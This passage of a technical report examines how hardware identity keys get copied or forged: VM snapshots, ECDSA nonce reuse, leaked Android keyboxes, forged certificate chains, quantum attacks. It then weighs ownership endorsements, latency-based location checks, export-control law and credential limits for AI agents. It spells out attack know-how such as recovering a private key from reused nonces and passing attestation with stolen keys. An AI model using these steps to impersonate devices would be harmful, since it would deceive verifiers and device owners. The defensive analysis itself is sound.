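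### Restored virtual machines and virtual TPMs

Ordinary virtual machines are easier to duplicate than enclaves. Administrators routinely save a snapshot of a virtual machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, to restore later or to start several machines from. A virtual TPM is software, so the hypervisor can save its keys and counters as well. If the snapshot includes them, every machine restored from it has the same private keys, copied without attacking any hardware. The snapshot would not include a key held in a physical TPM.

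Restoring an older state of a virtual TPM also reverses changes that a TPM is supposed to make permanent. Its counters return to their earlier values, and so does its record of wrong PIN guesses, which gives an attacker more attempts. Some virtualisation software can give a copied machine a new virtual TPM, but then the copy cannot use the old keys and has to enrol again. A confidential VM makes it harder for the operator to copy its memory, but the operator still supplies its disk and may be able to restart the VM from an old version of that disk.

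Restored machines can also leak a key to someone who has no access to them. Sardar and colleagues warn about copying or rolling back a random number generator, because two machines that start from the same internal state may produce the same "random" numbers. With ECDSA, this could mean signing two different messages with the same secret nonce *k*. Anyone who sees both signatures can then calculate

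*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *n*

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hashes of the messages, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the second halves of the signatures. In the earlier ECDSA example, *n* was 23, and the key produced *s* = 20 for a message with hash 10. If a restored copy of the machine uses the same nonce for a message with hash 4, it produces *s* = 5. The attacker divides 6 by 15 and gets 5, because 15 × 5 = 75 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Knowing that *k* = 5 is enough to calculate the private key.

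Many hypervisors notify a machine when they restore it, so it can refresh its random numbers. A confidential VM cannot rely on this notice, because a dishonest operator could withhold it. The VM can get new random numbers from the processor instead, but Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that were not random enough while reporting success. Signing software can avoid repeated nonces by calculating *k* from the private key and the message, so different messages get different nonces even on identical copies of a machine.

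## Copies made at the factory, by the certificate issuer or by mathematics

An attacker can impersonate a chip without going near it, even if the chip is kept in a guarded building. The factory may have kept a copy of the chip's private key, or a certificate issuer may have vouched for a key that was never in a chip. Somebody with a large enough quantum computer could also calculate the private key from the public one.

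### Keys made outside the chip

With key injection, factory equipment generates a chip's private key and writes it into the chip, so at least two copies exist for a time. The copy outside the chip may survive in a backup or a supplier's files, and anyone who steals it can impersonate the device.

This has gone wrong on Android phones. An app can create a key in a phone's secure hardware and obtain an attestation that describes the key and the phone's software. A bank might use the attestation to refuse modified phones. For years, manufacturers installed the signing keys for these attestations at the factory, often from a file called a keybox, which holds private keys and their certificates.

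*Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide by A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, explains how the leaks happened. Manufacturers normally encrypt each keybox so that only one phone's secure hardware can decrypt it, which makes a copied file useless. But development tools commonly have a test mode that accepts unencrypted keys, and keys leaked when manufacturers or their suppliers used unencrypted keyboxes outside controlled testing. Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes in phones on sale, but it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' own assurances because a fully automatic check is impractical.

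Anyone who can read the storage of such a phone can copy its keybox and import it into another device. That device can then sign false statements about itself with a genuine key and certificate chain. For example, it might sign a statement that it runs the manufacturer's original software when its owner has replaced that software.

Many buyers of leaked keyboxes want to get their own modified phones past such checks. A-SIT Plus thinks the keys are less useful for spreading malware widely, because criminals would need a steady supply of keys that Google has not yet revoked, and phishing is cheaper. Anecdotal community reports suggest that keys on sale often stop working within days or a couple of weeks, but they offer little evidence about keys that a thief uses sparingly and never sells.

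### One key for 100,000 phones

A leaked keybox can affect far more phones than the one it came from, because Android's privacy rules called for many phones to share each attestation key. The sharing was meant to stop services from recognising individual phones by their keys.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 phones, extracting a key costs €10,000, and each phone has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking its key in a given year:

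| | Each phone has its own key | All phones share one key |
|---|---|---|
| Phones exposed by one extraction | 1 | 100,000 |
| Attacker's cost per exposed phone | €10,000 | €0.10 |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 63% | 63% |
| Average number of phones exposed in a year | 1 | about 63,000 |
| Other phones that fail after revocation | 0 | 99,999 |

The chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%, in both columns, so sharing a key does not make a leak more likely in this example. But when a shared key leaks, every device that uses it is compromised. Secret Network had the same weakness, since all its servers held one master key and researchers needed to break into only one server to get it.

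Unique keys help less if the verifier accepts any genuine device. TEE.fail extracted an Intel key that belonged to a single server, and that key was enough to forge reports for a computer anywhere. But revoking a unique key disables only one machine, so the issuer has little reason to hesitate.

### Why revocation came late

Google publishes a list of revoked attestation keys, and verifiers are supposed to check every certificate against it. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google typically adds a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. But discovery may come long after the theft. Google finds leaks by analysing attestations in use, seeing keys on social media and other public sites, or receiving reports from researchers, so a thief who avoids all three can keep using the key.

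Google may also delay revoking a key that it knows has leaked. It usually does so if the affected phones can securely receive new keys first, and it considers how many phones would stop passing attestation. The delay spares owners who did nothing wrong, but verifiers continue to accept the leaked key in the meantime. A-SIT Plus recommends that services with stricter needs consider keeping their own revocation lists as well.

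### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's longer-term solution is Remote Key Provisioning, which Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes as follows:

1. During manufacture, the phone generates a permanent key pair. The private key stays in the phone's secure hardware, and the manufacturer sends the public key to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates new attestation keys and requests certificates for them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
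3. Google's servers check the signature against the public key from the factory and return certificates that generally last up to two months.
4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key, and requests more certificates when the old ones expire or run out.

The factory no longer handles private attestation keys, so a thief cannot steal them from its files. Phones also no longer need to share keys to protect privacy, because apps cannot recognise a phone by comparing keys. Google also divides the work so that the server that identifies the phone does not see its attestation keys. If a phone model's software is compromised, Google can stop issuing certificates to those phones until their owners install a fix.

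The change took longer than planned. Bires wrote that Google would require the new system in Android 13, but Android Developers describes it as optional in Android 15. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only the new system. Phones launched earlier may still hold factory keys, though A-SIT Plus rightly warns against assuming that all of those keys can leak, since many manufacturers encrypted them properly.

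Android Developers states that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older system. That is reasonable for leaks from factories, but it would be too strong for every kind of theft, because an attacker who breaks into a phone's secure hardware could still copy the keys inside. A stolen attestation key would normally be useful for two months at most. The permanent key would be more useful, because the thief could use it to request new certificates until Google noticed. Remote Key Provisioning also does not stop malware from using a key without copying it.

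### The new root certificate

In 2026, Google also changed the root certificate at the top of its attestation chains. The new root began signing on 1 February, and phones with Remote Key Provisioning moved to it completely by 10 April. Older phones with factory keys cannot switch. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* says they will use the old root indefinitely, so verifiers need to trust both roots.

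The new root therefore does not disable leaked keyboxes. An attacker with an unrevoked key can still present a chain that ends at the old root, whose current certificate is valid until March 2042. But the change lets verifiers easily tell the two systems apart. A service could accept only the new root for its most sensitive actions, which would exclude factory keys but also block everyone who owns an older phone.

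### Certificates for keys that were never in a chip

Remote Key Provisioning relies heavily on the list of public keys from the factory. According to Android Open Source Project documentation, the provisioning service must determine whether a device's public key can be trusted. If a dishonest employee added a public key whose private half was on a laptop, Google's servers could issue genuine certificates to that laptop. No one would have extracted a key from a phone, and every signature would be valid. Drake's dishonest registrar, who labels software keys as hardware, presents the same problem.

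An attacker may be able to act as an issuer without deceiving a real one. A key that an app creates in a genuine phone can sign any data, including another certificate. The attacker can use it to sign a certificate that falsely describes an ordinary software key as protected by hardware, then add that certificate to the bottom of the chain. All the signatures in the longer chain are correct. Android Developers therefore warns verifiers to trust only the description nearest the root, because the secure hardware did not issue any later ones.

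Checking the root certificate matters just as much. Phones that launched before Android 7 may have no hardware attestation, and Android includes a software substitute that produces the same kind of certificate. The substitute's signing key is in Android's public source code, so anyone can use it to make an attestation. A verifier that checked only the format of the certificates and the signatures between them would accept that attestation.

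### Trusting a root or pinning one device

A verifier that trusts a root accepts any device whose certificates lead back to that root. This is convenient for a bank with millions of customers, but it makes the bank depend on every manufacturer under the root. If a key leaks from a cheap phone, it can undermine checks on more expensive phones too.

The alternative is pinning. The verifier records a key from one particular device when it enrols, and afterwards accepts only that key. GrapheneOS, an operating system based on Android, recommends pinning for higher security, since a pinned device's attestations depend on its own hardware and not on the whole Android ecosystem. After a correct enrolment, the two approaches compare like this:

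| What the attacker has | Verifier trusts any device under the root | Verifier has pinned this device's key |
|---|---|---|
| A key leaked from another device | accepts | rejects |
| A certificate issued for a software key | accepts | rejects |
| A copy of this device's own key | accepts | accepts |
| Malware that can request signatures from this device | accepts | accepts |

Pinning depends on recording the right key at enrolment. If the verifier records an attacker's key instead, it will keep accepting the attacker and rejecting the real device. The root certificate helps here, although physically checking the device is better. The verifier also has to pin a key that doesn't change with the firmware, or the check would fail after every update.

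A company that runs its AI agents on 40 of its own servers could pin all 40 keys as the machines arrive. A customer who rents whichever GPU is free cannot do this as easily, because they may get a different GPU each time. The cloud company could publish a list of its GPUs' public keys, which would at least exclude keys stolen from machines elsewhere, but the customer would have to trust the list.

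### From the public key to the private key

All these defences work only if nobody can calculate a private key from its public key. With elliptic-curve keys, it is easy to calculate the public key from the private key but hard to do the reverse. The chip starts with a standard point *G* on a curve and adds *d* copies of it together, using a special rule for adding points. The number *d* is the private key, and the resulting point is the public key.

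A small example is the curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, using only remainders after division by 17. If *G* is the point (5, 1), the first seven multiples are:

| *d* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) |

An attacker who sees the public key (0, 6) can find that *d* = 7 by working through the multiples of *G*, but this would take far too long with a 256-bit key. The chip holds *d*, so it can compute its public key quickly by doubling points instead of adding *G* one step at a time. An attacker who doesn't know *d* can't use this shortcut. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), the best known attacks using ordinary computers need roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. For a 256-bit key, that is about 2¹²⁸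 steps, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

### Did the NSA choose weak curves?

A hidden weakness in a standard curve could make this calculation much easier. That matters for device identity because Android's attestation keys use the P-256 curve and Google's new root uses P-384, both from a set that NIST published in 2000.

Each curve has a constant produced by hashing a number, called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Hashing prevented the agency from choosing the constants directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had grounds for suspicion, since the NSA did put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

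The best available explanation for the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke asking for a pay rise. In October, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a different origin. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the current time. Valsorda confirmed the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256 came from a run started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

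This leaves very little room for a deliberate choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to target a hypothetical class of weak curves using 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out their method.

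The generator produced roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda's count of 16 curves per second is meant to allow for this. In theory, someone with a billion options could still find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million. But researchers would probably have discovered a weakness that common in more than 25 years of work, so a backdoor in these curves is now very unlikely.

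The result does not make existing keys easier to attack, because the seeds were always public. Generating *private* keys this way at a factory would be a serious problem. An attacker who knew the year of manufacture could try every second of that year as a starting value, about 32 million in all, and compare the resulting public keys with the one in the device's certificate.

### What a quantum computer would change

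A large quantum computer could calculate the private key even if the curve has no flaw. It would use Shor's 1994 algorithm, in which the number of steps grows only moderately with the length of the key. RSA, the older type of key used in Google's previous root, is also vulnerable.

A quantum computer powerful enough to break a key is hard to build because its basic units, called qubits, make frequent errors, so a reliable "logical" qubit has to combine many physical ones. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that 1,200 logical qubits would be enough to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. On superconducting hardware, that would take a few minutes and fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The team, mostly from Google, withheld the design of the attack but published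 a cryptographic proof that it exists.

Quantum computers that use atoms as qubits might need even fewer of them. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that 26,000 could break a P-256 key in a few days, under what it calls plausible assumptions. It notes that the most advanced quantum processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but holding atoms in place is much easier than calculating with them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says no existing machine can break these keys, but it takes Google's recent priorities as a sign that Google is worried about 2030.

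A slow quantum computer would be enough to attack device identities, because a chip's certificate may expose the same public key for ten years and an attacker could spend days computing the private key from it. Babbush and colleagues distinguish slow quantum computers from fast ones because some cryptocurrency payments expose a public key for only minutes before they become final.

An issuer's key would be the most valuable target. Google's root certificate is public, and someone who calculated its private key could certify any number of fake phones. Breaking this 384-bit key would take a larger machine than breaking a 256-bit one, but the attacker would have to do it only once.

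### Replacing keys in chips already in use

Signatures have one advantage over encryption here. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, but a signature forged in 2035 can't be used for a login that took place in 2026. Verifiers therefore only need to stop accepting the old keys before a suitable quantum computer exists. This is manageable for a website, which can generate a new key in seconds, but much harder for a chip whose permanent start-up code can handle only the old type of signature.

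Some existing chips could still get a new identity. If updatable firmware can use a random secret in the fuses, an update could derive a post-quantum key from that secret. The chip would sign the new public key with its old private key, and the manufacturer would issue a certificate. The manufacturer has to issue it before attackers can calculate old private keys, because after that a signature no longer shows that the request came from the chip. The method also fails if the fuses contain only the elliptic-curve private key, because anyone who calculated that key could derive the new one as well.

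The start-up code may remain a weakness after such an update. If it checks firmware with an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the manufacturer's signature on malicious firmware. If the attacker also had a way to install that firmware, and the chip lets firmware use the fused secret, the attacker might be able to read the secret.

Android has begun adopting signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* describes support in Android 17 for ML-DSA, one such standard. Apps can create ML-DSA keys in a phone's secure hardware, the start-up checks can use the new signatures, and attestation chains are beginning to move to them. Secure hardware has little memory, which is a problem because an ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256.

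Other parts of the identity system are further behind on post-quantum protection. An ML-DSA root is only planned. Google lists post-quantum protection for Remote Key Provisioning as future work, and the Android Open Source Project still specifies elliptic-curve keys for it.

Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets 2029 as the company's target for the wider migration to post-quantum cryptography and gives priority to authentication. A June executive order requires post-quantum signatures on the most important US federal systems by the end of 2031, according to eWeek's *Google Cloud’s 2029 Quantum-Security Roadmap*. Google's new elliptic-curve root certificate does not expire until July 2035, so verifiers may have to stop trusting it well before then.

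## Proving which machine holds the key and where it is

An attestation report does not show who has the machine or where it is. TEE.fail made this gap serious, because a customer now needs to know whether an Intel server is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench.

In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" to mean cryptographic evidence that a machine is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. They argue that customers already trust the provider not to attack its own hardware, so a verifier should at least be able to check who the provider is. *Proof of Cloud*, a 2025 paper by the same group, argues that this trust is justified because a provider caught tampering with its servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This argument is weaker for a small operator and does not cover a dishonest employee.

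The four designs below each add a second signature or certificate to ordinary attestation. They differ in who vouches for the machine and in how the verifier links that statement to the attestation report.

### AMD's VLEK

An AMD server normally signs its reports with the VCEK, which it derives from a secret in its own fuses. A Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces that key with one that belongs to a cloud company. AMD keeps a secret seed for each company that enrols, and the key reaches a server like this:

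1. The cloud company sends AMD the server's unique identifier, called CHIP_ID, and a firmware version.
2. AMD derives a secret for that version from the company's seed and encrypts it so that only the named chip can decrypt it.
3. The company loads the encrypted secret into the chip, which can then sign reports with the VLEK.
4. AMD issues a certificate for the VLEK that names the company.

A verifier can require reports to be signed with a particular company's VLEK. An attacker's own server then fails the check, because it can sign only with its VCEK. It fails even if the attacker has extracted the VCEK and can forge any report with it.

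According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), a VLEK is unique to a company and a firmware version, not to a chip, so all of a company's servers of one generation sign with the same key if they run the same firmware. As with the shared keys on Android phones, a thief who extracts the key from one server can forge reports for all of them. Shen and Qin's attack gave a Milan server's administrator control of the small processor that handles such secrets, so an insider might be able to copy a VLEK in a similar way.

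Revoking a stolen VLEK could also be difficult. The certificates last seven years, and AMD's definition gives them all the serial number zero. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, so a list probably couldn't cancel one VLEK without cancelling the others from the same issuer. It would be more practical to install new firmware on the whole fleet and have verifiers reject the old version.

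### Platform Ownership Endorsements and TEE Anchor

In Intel's design, described in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), the cloud company signs a statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. The statement identifies the server by its Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a number that also appears in Intel's certificate for the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The verifier checks the Intel certificates as usual, then compares the PIID in the PCK certificate with the one in the statement.

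Suppose a cloud company has endorsed a server with PIID 51, and an attacker owns a server with PIID 88. The attacker extracts the PCK from server 88, forges a report and attaches the company's endorsement for server 51. The forged report can describe any software, but the certificate for the stolen key contains PIID 88, which the attacker cannot change without invalidating Intel's signature. The verifier rejects the report because that PIID doesn't match the one in the endorsement.

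Intel does not sign the endorsement, so the verifier has to get the signer's root certificate from a source it trusts. The signer may be a contractor acting for the owner. Bronk and colleagues recommend that verification software show the names of both the signer and the owner, because users could otherwise easily miss that a valid signature came from the wrong company.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Any organisation can set up its own certificate authority and sign a certificate for each machine's Chip ID. This is a permanent identifier that each vendor already provides under a different name. Sakurai chose it over the attestation key because security updates change attestation keys, so the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time.

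A forged report fails here for the same reason as in Intel's design, provided the verifier takes the chip's identifier from a source the attacker cannot forge. On AMD servers, the identifier is a field in the report called CHIP_ID. An attacker who has stolen a VCEK, the key that signs these reports, could put another chip's CHIP_ID in that field, so the verifier must also check which chip AMD certified the key for.

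Neither design stops an attacker from forwarding a genuine report from an endorsed machine. The attacker could rent a confidential VM on server 51, request a report from it and present that report to a customer whose data is going to server 88. The identifier would be correct, so, as with other relays, the customer can detect the attack only if the report is also tied to the connection.

TEE Anchor adds very little delay. Checking the organisation's certificate took about 5.2 milliseconds for an Intel TDX report, which increased the total verification time by 36%. For SGX, the check took about 5.5 milliseconds but increased the total by only 4.5%, because ordinary verification used a slow remote Microsoft service. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no suitable Arm hardware was on sale.

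### Data Center Execution Assurance

The two endorsement schemes identify a machine but provide no evidence about its hypervisor. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, covers both by using the server's TPM as a second witness. The cloud company certifies the TPM's endorsement key, which shows that the TPM is in one of its servers. In the stronger version, for customers who rent a whole server and install their own hypervisor, the process is:

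1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while the physical TPM holds those measurements. The physical TPM signs a hash of this key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same key in its Intel report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the Intel report and the TPM's signed measurements. It checks both certificate chains, compares the key hashes, and checks that the two sets of measurements agree.

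The design is meant to stop what the paper calls a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker runs the confidential VM at home and forwards its TPM requests to a real cloud server. If the attacker substitutes evidence from a different TPM, the key hash in the Intel report is wrong. If the attacker modifies the cloud server's hypervisor to relay requests, the measurements change and the attestation key stops working. The paper includes a formal proof that evidence passing every check comes from a single machine.

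That proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, and TEE.fail makes this assumption unsafe. An attacker with a PCK from their own server could rent a genuine cloud server, collect its TPM evidence, and forge an Intel report containing the matching key hash and measurements. The measurements would not reveal the forgery because, as the paper acknowledges, two servers with the same software produce the same values. To detect it, the verifier would also need to check that the processor named in Intel's certificate belongs to the cloud company. The paper suggests combining DCEA with Intel's endorsements, mainly to cover both ownership and the hypervisor, and doing so would also close this gap.

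DCEA is much slower than TEE Anchor. In tests of 500 runs each, a physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds to sign its measurements and a virtual TPM about 300. Comparing the measurements took about another 200 milliseconds. The paper gives a total of roughly 600 milliseconds, including the Intel report. As with PRA-TLS, the delay matters mainly to services that open many short connections.

### When an endorsed machine leaves the building

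An endorsed server can still pass the check after a data-centre employee takes it home. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe this case for Intel's endorsements, where the server keeps its PIID and so continues to pass until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. The other designs have the same problem, because everything they check travels with the server.

| | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier matches | When a stolen server stops passing |
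|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for an enrolled cloud company | the company's name in the key's certificate | when verifiers require firmware for which the server has no VLEK |
| Intel's endorsements | the owner, or a signer acting for it | PIID | when the endorsement expires |
| DCEA | the cloud company, by certifying the TPM | the virtual TPM's key and the software measurements | when the company revokes the TPM's certificate |
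| TEE Anchor | the organisation that manages the machine | Chip ID | when the organisation revokes the machine's certificate |

Endorsements created with Intel's tool last five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. The draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement. An issuer can revoke the certificate that signed it, but this also cancels every other endorsement signed by that certificate. TEE Anchor lets an organisation revoke one machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD, and checking the revocation list added less than a millisecond. But somebody first has to notice that the server is missing, and a dishonest organisation will not revoke the certificate.

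The employee may not need to keep the server for long, because copying the PCK takes minutes once the equipment is ready. The copied key belongs to an endorsed machine, so reports forged with it on any computer would pass both Intel's endorsement check and TEE Anchor. This would still work after the employee had returned the server to its rack, where inventory checks would find nothing wrong.

Intel provides a factory reset that gives a server a new PIID. Bronk and colleagues recommend it when a server changes owner, and note that old endorsements no longer match the server afterwards. But a thief with the old PCK could still forge reports that carry the old PIID and match the old endorsement. The reset is more useful before the first endorsement, which is when Sakurai recommends it, because it can then make keys copied during delivery useless.

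The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, tries to verify where chips are by keeping a shared register of which Chip IDs are at which sites. According to Sakurai, its methods include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and new entries need a majority vote. This makes it harder to remove a chip unnoticed, but costs far more than issuing a certificate. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest that future designs could reduce trust in manufacturers by using PUFs to create root keys. That might help against a dishonest factory, but it wouldn't reveal that a chip had been moved, because the PUF moves with it.

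### Measuring distance with a clock

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips also need to know where the chips are. A buyer with permission to install GPUs in Malaysia could ship them to China, where attestation would work equally well. One proposed location check measures how long the chip takes to answer a challenge.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A challenge and its answer cover the distance twice. If *T* is the total time in milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres can be at most

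*d* ≤ 200 × *T*/2 = 100 × *T*

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed answer after 12 milliseconds. If the signals travelled through fibre, the chip can be no more than 1,200 km away, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. That raises the limit to 1,800 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

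The test can confirm that a chip is near the server, but a slow answer does not show that it is far away. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen, or it could be next door on a congested network. *Proof of Cloud* criticises such methods because of network noise. A regulator would have to decide how many failed tests justify an inspection.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. The separate TPM that Weinhold and colleagues tested took 210 milliseconds to produce a report. At 100 km per millisecond, that alone allows a distance of 21,000 km, which is more than the distance between any two points on Earth. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time the hardware could possibly need to sign. If it subtracts 210 milliseconds and the attacker finds a way to sign in 190, the chip can be 2,000 km farther away than the verifier calculates.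 A better protocol would have the chip answer immediately with a fast keyed hash and send the slow signature afterwards.

### A relay fails, but a copied key passes

A smuggler might put a computer near the measuring server and have it forward each challenge to the chip. This doesn't help, because the challenge still has to reach the chip and the answer still has to come back. Suppose the approved data centre is 50 km from the server, the chip needs 2 milliseconds to answer, and the verifier allows 5 milliseconds in total:

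| Where the chip is | What answers the challenge | Shortest possible time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved data centre | the chip | 2.5 ms | pass |
| Shenzhen | the chip, directly | 28 ms | fail |
| Shenzhen | the chip, through a relay beside the server | 28 ms | fail |
| Shenzhen | a computer in the approved data centre with a copy of the chip's key | about 2.5 ms | pass |

The last row shows that the test measures the distance to the key, which is the same as the distance to the chip only if the key exists nowhere else. Once somebody has copied the key, a cheap computer near the server can respond on behalf of a GPU anywhere in the world, and more precise timing will not reveal this.

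An attacker may need only one server's key to forge attestation reports, but a smuggler hiding 1,000 GPUs from individual checks would have to extract 1,000 keys. A method that requires days of laboratory work on each chip would therefore threaten export controls much less than one that runs as software. So far, no one has publicly extracted an identity key from an AI accelerator.

Distance checks also do little against server theft. They could reveal that a stolen server has gone to another country, but an employee who takes it across town adds only a fraction of a millisecond to its response time. Endorsements and distance checks cover different risks, and a customer worried about physical attacks needs evidence about the room the server is in, not just the region.

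### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced stricter export compliance on 30 November 2026. It will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

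How much a short delay proves depends on whether the GPU or the server's software produces the answers. The operator cannot easily fake a short delay if each GPU signs a fresh challenge with its own key. But if the software produces the answers, an operator who controls the server could alter them or run the software somewhere else, and customers who smuggle chips have the most reason to do so.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the act's main requirement, which gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism must use techniques that are feasible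 on the day the act becomes law.

The mechanism can be outside the chip, despite its name. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify, and so would location checks based on network delay. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company statements as an option. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill does not require inspections to be random or unannounced. The objection is sound because an operator with advance notice could bring chips back, or borrow similar ones, for the day. An inspector who has each chip sign a challenge could at least detect the borrowed ones, unless the operator has copied the missing chips' keys.

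The industry disagrees about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds abroad is better evidence that the company considers some form of tracking practical.

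The act is now part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days. On 9 December the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The options described above come from the March version, and negotiators may have changed them. If the final law keeps them, the Commerce Department will decide whether exporters must measure their chips' location or can send inspectors instead.

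## Issuing, monitoring and revoking credentials when copying is possible

Location and ownership checks cannot tell a copied key from the original. An organisation can still limit the damage from a copy, mostly by deciding in advance how much each key can do and how quickly verifiers will stop accepting it.

### Issuing the key

A key is safest when it is generated inside the device that will use it, because no factory file or administrator's laptop then holds a copy. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for people who log in to US federal services, define a non-exportable key as one that protected hardware generates, stores and uses. The main processor must also be unable to obtain the key or reprogram the hardware to release it. NIST requires such keys at its highest assurance level and recommends hardware that has passed independent security tests.

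This rule suits a security key or a separate TPM, but is harder to apply to a server. NIST lists TEEs as acceptable hardware, but describes everything on its list as separate from the main processor. Intel's enclaves and confidential VMs run on the main processor, and TEE.fail copied a key from one of those enclaves. An organisation that wants the protection NIST describes should specify a separate security chip, not just "a TEE".

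Some keys are designed to be copied. A synced passkey, for example, is stored in the cloud so that its owner can use it on several devices. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* accepts these keys only up to the middle assurance level. Each login includes a flag that indicates whether the key can be synced, so a service could refuse syncable keys when a human approves an agent's most dangerous actions. Unless the service also checks an attestation, it has to trust the device to set the flag correctly.

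Each agent should have a different key for each service, as in Ganesan's design. If 20 agents each use five services and share one key, a thief who copies it can impersonate any agent at any service. With 100 separate keys, a thief who copies one gets only one agent's access to one service, and revoking that key leaves the other 99 working. Separate keys help less if the thief extracts a secret that protects everything in the chip, as in the faulTPM attack.

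NIST requires the issuer to record every key linked to an account and the dates of important events, such as enrolment and renewal. For a server, the record should also show who has had custody of the machine since before enrolment, because someone could have copied a chip's root secret during delivery. NIST counts lost login devices as compromised, and damaged ones too, in case somebody has extracted the secret.

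### Limiting what a copied key can do

Tying a token to a key protects against theft of the token, but someone who has copied the key can use both. Short token lifetimes still help, because the thief has to keep returning to the verifier for new tokens, and the verifier can refuse once it knows about the theft. Ending the login session is not enough to remove a thief because, as NIST warns, access tokens and the refresh tokens used to renew them may remain valid long afterward.

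Narrow permissions, such as those in a mandate, limit what the thief can do in the meantime. For the most dangerous actions, the service can also require a second approval signed with a key on a different device. For example, a thief with only the agent's key could then read a repository but not publish a package. The second key needs its own device because an intruder who controls a laptop may be able to use every key on it.

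### Signature counters

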